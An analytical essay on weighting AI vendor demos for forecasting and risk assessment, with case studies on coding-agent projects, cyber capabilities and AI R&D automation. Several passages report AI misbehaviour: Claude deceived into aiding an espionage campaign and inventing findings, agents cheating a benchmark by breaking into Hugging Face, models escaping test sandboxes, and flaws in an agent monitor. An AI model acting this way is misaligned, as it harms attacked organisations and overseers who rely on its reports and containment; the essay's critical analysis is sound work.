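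Two days after Lin's post, a developer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) checked the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had given no build instructions and identified no working version. While embedding-shapes acknowledged that Cursor had never explicitly said the browser worked, they thought the post implied it did.

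This was a fair complaint about the evidence, but weaker support for the suspicion that the browser had never worked. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, and its agents made up to about 1,000 an hour, so 100 consecutive commits could represent as little as six minutes of work. Cursor had also chosen to let agents leave minor errors for others to fix, which kept the error rate low but meant that the code was rarely completely clean. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains that requiring every commit to be correct brought the whole system to a halt, because many agents would try to fix the same small mistake.

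By 19 January Cursor had added instructions, and Willison (2026), an outsider, got the browser running. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, he reports that it rendered Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign, and that his own site was legible with a few glitches. He took the glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

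The claim that FastRender was built "from scratch" was still overstated. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer, reports that the agents used an outside library, Taffy, for some of the page layout. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine instead of waiting for other agents to write a new one, though an agent had switched JavaScript off anyway. Lin blamed his instructions, which hadn't specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. Certain libraries were banned in a later run.

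The run itself appears to have lasted a week without human intervention, as claimed. But Cursor revised the instructions between runs because, in Lin's words, "we wanted to see success". An early version's architecture could not grow into a full browser, and the first attempts with a single agent failed quickly. A forecaster should count these as earlier tries, even though Cursor presumably learned something from each.

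Cursor's browser is strong evidence that agents could produce a very large program that partly works, and forecasters no longer have to take Cursor's word for it. Within two weeks of the demonstration, one person using a single agent had built a 20,000-line browser in three days (Willison, 2026). This confirms the basic capability, but it makes Cursor's million lines and 2,000 simultaneous agents look less important.

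Willison's forecast shows a sensible way to respond. Earlier that January, he predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. After running Cursor's browser, he thought he might have been off by three years. He then raised the standard, predicting that a small team using AI would build a production-grade browser by 2029. He became much more confident that agents could build a browser, but didn't assume that a reliable one was imminent.

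### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can execute. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work, merged its changes and started again. Carlini reported that the compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and that it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

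The agents worked without supervision, but Carlini helped them by putting most of his effort into the tests and into feedback they could use. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug in the kernel, he had GCC, the standard open-source compiler, build most of the files and Claude's compiler build the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had built, so different agents could work on different bugs. This method works only when a correct program already exists to compare with.

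Carlini also disclosed several weaknesses in the result. The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The demo video used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Programs built with the compiler ran more slowly than those built with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and fixes to the compiler often broke features that already worked.

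Outsiders soon found that the example program in the compiler's instructions failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) tested the compiler on the Linux kernel and the database program SQLite. The compiler processed all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking them failed with about 40,000 errors. This appears to conflict with Carlini's report of a kernel that started successfully, but the two tests may have used different kernel settings, because the errors came from two optional features.

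The SQLite build gave correct answers but took 2 hours 6 minutes to run a benchmark that a build compiled by GCC without optimisation finished in 10 seconds. The resulting figure of 737 times slower is misleading on its own, because one of the 42 operations took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total. Without that operation, the program would have been roughly 10 to 15 times slower than GCC's build, which is still poor.

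A more important question for forecasters was whether the agents had built a general compiler or one fitted to its tests. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He noted that many AI demonstrations don't provide these. He called the compiler a milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing tests, and he expected the compiler to generalise poorly. He also saw nothing novel in it, and thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

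Regehr (2026) came close to a direct test. John Regehr's group makes two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs to expose compiler bugs. Someone had already reported that Claude's compiler silently gave wrong results on 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr reduced each failure he found to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, neither tool found another failure in an overnight run of about 200,000 programs.

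This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Lattner's criticism, since a compiler fitted narrowly to its tests would probably have kept failing in new ways. But the two tools generate programs that use only part of the C language, and the repaired compiler was not the one Anthropic had demonstrated. Regehr thought many programmers couldn't write such a capable compiler in six months, but he also thought people who work on production compilers wouldn't find it useful even as a prototype.

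A forecaster could have named this test on launch day, as step 6 recommends. If random programs had still exposed new bugs after dozens of fixes, the forecaster should have treated the compiler mainly as proof that agents can satisfy a given set of tests. As it turned out, the compiler supports a somewhat broader conclusion, that agents can write large, working programs in a well-understood field when good tests exist. It is much weaker evidence about software that has no predecessor to learn from or compare with.

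### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, was written mainly in the language Zig, and its rewrite in Rust has become another showpiece for coding agents. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so a forecaster should treat the rewrite as a vendor demonstration even though Bun is widely used.

Ports suit agents unusually well because the old program defines the correct behaviour and its tests can often check the new version. Lattner expects rewrites and migrations to become routine work for AI, and Regehr finds current models very good at carrying ideas from one programming language to another. A forecaster can therefore learn a good deal from a successful port about other ports of well-tested programs, but little about whether agents can design a new program or decide what it should do.

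Even if the port passes the old tests, outsiders can still check whether anyone changed or removed tests during the port, and how much of the new code uses Rust's "unsafe" mode, which switches off some of the protections that make Rust attractive. They can also compare speed, memory use and the number of bug reports in the months after release. If serious new bugs keep appearing at several times the old rate, a forecaster would have good reason to reverse an update based on the tests.

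Lin reported that agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one interface framework, Solid, to another, React, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed automatic checks but still needed careful review. Because the code is private, only Cursor could carry out that review, so a forecaster should give this example less weight than a public port of similar size.

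### Ignoring demos or treating them as early signs

Some people would skip the procedure and ignore demos until somebody outside the company replicates them. The entrepreneur Austen Allred proposed a version of this rule in a March 2024 post that *Introducing Devin* quotes. He wrote that if a company shows its model only in tightly controlled demos, everyone should assume that it is fake and doesn't work well yet.

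The rule is easy to follow, hard for a vendor to exploit, and sacrifices less accuracy than one might expect. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and sees an edited video with a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The correct forecast is 29%, so ignoring the video leaves the forecaster 9 points too low. Treating it as a single announced attempt, with a ratio of 10, would give 71%, which is 43 points too high. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the expected penalty for a mistake grows with the square of the gap, so trusting the video adds 25 times as much expected penalty as ignoring it.

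A forecaster doesn't have to wait long for independent tests when the vendor publishes its code. Willison had Cursor's browser running five days after the announcement, and users found the compiler's first failure within hours. Independent tests of closed products can take much longer, as with Devin, but videos of those products also tend to be the least informative.

Allred's rule does badly when a company makes one announced attempt at something new, or when it publishes a score that outsiders cannot check for months. In the first case, the correct forecast in the example is 71%, and a forecaster who ignores the result is 51 points too low. In the second, a forecaster who ignored o3's scores until its release would have spent four months with a FrontierMath forecast about 30 points too low. The rule also goes beyond caution by telling people to assume that the demo is fake, since a lack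 of evidence that a system works is not evidence that it doesn't.

Others treat demos as leading indicators because benchmarks lag behind what the best systems can do. Carlini makes the best case for this. He wants to find what models can barely do today to prepare for what they will do reliably later, and he had tried the compiler project on every model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. These results together are much more informative than the Opus 4.6 result alone, because they come from the same project and include the failures.

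Benchmarks would have been slow to show this, because even METR's suite has very few tasks longer than two working days, and a compiler like this one takes months of work. Automatic scoring can also be too generous, as METR (2025) cautioned. Outsiders who use and criticise a large program sometimes find faults that a benchmark would miss.

A forecaster who follows demos sees mostly the projects that worked, even though Carlini and Lin both described earlier failures. Demos also don't show the rate of improvement, and that rate caused most of the uncertainty in the SWE-bench example. Carlini's sequence suggests the next model will write a better compiler, but it can't show whether a dependable one is six months or three years away.

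Ignoring demos works better for closed products and for questions about reliability, adoption or dates, especially where a benchmark still has room to rise. Treating demos as early signs of capability works better when existing tests have become too easy, the task has a clear standard of success and outsiders can examine the result. A forecaster who doesn't want to estimate a likelihood ratio each time could use about 1.1 for an edited video of a closed system when the question has a deadline, and save larger updates for programs that someone other than the vendor has run.

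## How a risk assessor should weight a vendor demonstration

A risk assessor has to decide whether a system is dangerous enough to justify a precaution, such as delaying its release, limiting who can use it or improving the defences of its likely targets. A forecaster who says 1% when the right figure is 3% loses very little accuracy. The same error could be serious for an assessor, because a false alarm may delay a release by a few weeks, while a missed danger may do many times as much harm.

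An unreliable agent may also do harm, because a hacker who can keep trying needs to get in only once. An agent that succeeds on 5% of tries would be useless for most jobs, but it would probably get in at least once in 20 tries if nobody noticed the failures and stopped it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would avert if the danger is real, and p the probability that the danger is real. Taking the precaution costs C in either case. Going without it costs pL on average. The assessor should therefore act when pL is greater than C, or

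p > C/L.

Suppose a precaution costs one-fiftieth of the loss it would avert, so it is worth taking if the chance that a system is dangerous exceeds 2%. The assessor initially puts that chance at 1%. In the earlier example, a demo picked as the best of 20 tries had a likelihood ratio of 1.6. It moves the odds from 1:99 to 1.6:99, or about 1.6%, which is still below the threshold. A single announced trial, with a ratio of 10, raises the probability to about 9%, which is enough to justify the precaution.

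| Evidence | Success rate that counts as dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger | Expected loss without the precaution (if the precaution costs 1) | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 1 | 1% | 0.5 | No |
| Best of 20 tries | 50% (against 5%) | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.8 | No |
| One announced try | 50% (against 5%) | 10 | 9.2% | 4.6 | Yes |
| Best of 20 tries | 5% (against 0.1%) | 32 | 24% | 12 | Yes |

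The last row uses the same selected demo as the second, but to judge whether the system succeeds occasionally or almost never. Assessors therefore have to decide how often a system must succeed to be dangerous before they can weight a demo. If occasional success is enough, even a heavily selected video can justify a precaution, as long as the system really did the task.

To raise an assessor's probability from 1% to the 2% threshold, a demo needs a likelihood ratio of just over 2. If the assessor is deciding whether a system succeeds 50% of the time or 5%, a successful run meets that requirement only if the vendor picked it from 13 or fewer tries. An assessor who can get only one fact from a vendor should probably ask for the number of tries.

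A demo that falls short of the threshold for a precaution can still justify a test. At a 1.6% chance of danger, going without the precaution has an expected cost of 0.8, where the precaution costs 1. With a perfect test, the assessor would take the precaution only when the danger is real, at an expected cost of 0.016. The test is therefore worth up to 78% of the cost of the precaution. Real tests are worth less because they miss some dangers, and a test is no use if the harm could happen before the result arrives. But many tests are far cheaper than holding back a product.

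In practice, the loss L is the hardest number to estimate. If it were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.2%, and the assessor should have acted before seeing any demo.

### What a vendor gains from reporting danger

Vendors clearly gain from exaggerating useful skills, but their incentives are mixed when the skill is dangerous. A company that reports that its model can hack gets attention for the model, and perhaps support for rules that burden its rivals. It may also scare customers, attract regulators or have to delay a release under its own safety policy. Forecasters can overrate these reasons to stay quiet. Epoch AI thinks that is a small part of why respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated the chance that OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise.

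*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), a much-disputed example, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work.

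Although Anthropic did not stage the campaign as a demo, it did choose what outsiders could learn about it. Its account was more informative than most launch videos because it included a rough success rate. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of intrusions, and if that means three to six, the attackers got into 10 to 20% of their targets. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

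The 80 to 90% figure left out what may have been the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to do this and that it took the most human effort, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, and called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The article's opening misstated Anthropic's claim, reporting at least 30 breaches when Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets.

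Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Beaumont also thought the techniques were standard and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber security agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the affair "a marketing stunt". A columnist for SC Media wrote that major disclosures of state espionage typically come with government involvement, statements from victims and independent analysis.

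Critics were right that nobody outside Anthropic could check the 80 to 90% figure. But Card's description seems too harsh, because Anthropic also admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards and that its model invented results. The exact percentage mattered little to a company deciding whether to improve its defences. If Beaumont was right that existing tools could detect these techniques, the precaution was cheap, so even a small probability justified it. But then the company should already have been using those tools, so the report gave it little new reason to act.

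In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne argued that even people who think AI hacking is feeble now would be foolish to assume it will stay that way. Events in 2026 supported him. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber security benchmark. Claude models escaped test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off and got into other organisations' real systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both incidents, and METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the first. These break-ins are good evidence of what agents could do by mid-2026, but they do not confirm Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, which people directed using older models.

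### Cyber security ratings and outside tests

OpenAI's safety framework has two top levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. As a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, according to the model's system card (safety report). In September, in *Path to Astra*, it gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating. The threshold rule recommends a precautionary rating when the possible loss is large, since waiting for proof means accepting the risk in the meantime.

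One outside result was consistent with the Critical rating. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. TNW reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. These results reflect how inclined the models were to attack as well as how capable they were, so they do not directly test whether Astra deserved the rating.

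Claude Mythos Preview looked less exceptional in outside tests than its reputation suggested. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate judged it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every evaluation that covered both, including the UK institute's broader challenges. On a cyber security benchmark that Microsoft ran, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the trend in earlier models predicted.

A forecaster could reasonably conclude that Mythos Preview was no great surprise, but that would not show an assessor that it was safe, because a model can be exactly on trend and still be the first one able to do serious damage. The tie with GPT-5.5 also matters to the assessor because withholding Mythos prevents less harm once attackers can use an equally capable model from another company. L is therefore smaller, and the threshold for withholding Mythos rises.

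### How much AI research AI does

AI companies also report how much of their own research they have automated with AI. This automation could help a company overtake its rivals, which investors like to hear, but it could also leave less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was much weaker at choosing what to work on. The company also said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI used a different measure, estimating that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. None of these figures is the share of research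 that AI could do alone, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, mainly benchmarks, may not reflect automation in practice.

A small outside trial came closer to testing whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave questions from unpublished research to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, but they fit Anthropic's own description of a model that is better at execution than at judgment.

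Research can still speed up a great deal if people supply the judgment. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

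Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both figures could be right. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job takes about half as long.

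Dismissing the staff's claims altogether would also have been a mistake. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But outsiders can't fully check METR's higher estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's work also suggests that Anthropic may have understated a danger. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the threshold is reached, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own development closely. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic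 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already reached the threshold.

In an earlier review from May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic had not shown it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own tests of the model, and the lack of public reports that it had automated any key field, were better reasons to believe the conclusion.

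On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day earlier the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it. The two statements are compatible. If better security takes months to build, a company that waits until a model has clearly met the threshold will have that security too late.

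### The case against acting on demos

An assessor who follows the threshold rule will raise many false alarms. In the example of the single announced trial, the probability of danger is 9.2%, so about ten out of eleven such precautions will be unnecessary. People may stop listening after the first few false alarms.

The rule can include this cost. Let R be the damage that a false alarm does to the assessor's credibility. The assessor should then act only when pL is greater than C + (1 − p)R, which gives

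p > (C + R)/(L + R).

With C at 1 and L at 50, an R of 4 raises the threshold from 2% to 9.3%, just above the probability after the announced trial. Anyone who thinks a false alarm is at least four times as bad as the burden of the precaution should therefore not act on that trial. But R depends on what the assessor does. A public warning that proves wrong may be very embarrassing, while a private request for a test hardly affects anyone's reputation. Missing a real danger also damages credibility.

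Vendors can also exploit an assessor who takes their warnings at face value. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this case against Anthropic, which announced in November 2026 that it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could tell when the run began. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products and asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though this may have been because a stock index was adding the company that day.

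This is a good argument against rewarding claims that nobody can check, but a weaker one for ignoring them, since a vendor can profit from a true warning. Assessors can ask for precautions that give the vendor no advantage, such as handing over the logs of every run or letting outsiders repeat the test. They can also give more weight to a warning when the vendor gives something up by acting on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead over its rivals. If so, holding it back was stronger evidence of real concern than delaying a training run that outsiders cannot observe.

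### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies and other developers signed a White House accord that included a voluntary promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. Such evaluators could supply much of what a demo leaves out by counting failed runs, reading complete logs and examining models the public has never seen.

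Anthropic has carried out a substantial part of its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, got less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

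METR's November report on the pace of research did not come out of this arrangement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the work began well before the pledge and was separate from it. Still, the amount Anthropic redacted from the report is a reason for caution, because deep access helps METR more than it helps an assessor who can read only the public version.

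OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for short projects with set topics. Apollo gets a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the projects but concluded that they fell well short of Altman's promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed.

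Short projects can still find important faults. METR's *Updates* reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubted that six people could audit a leading AI developer at all. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and have to leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and is paying for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. An assessor should give a favourable finding from Accenture less weight than one from an evaluator with no such ties.

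One term of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI could be especially useful to assessors. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI might have a legitimate reason for confidentiality, but readers would at least know that it had been asked, whereas viewers of a launch video that omits a success rate almost never know whether anyone asked for it.
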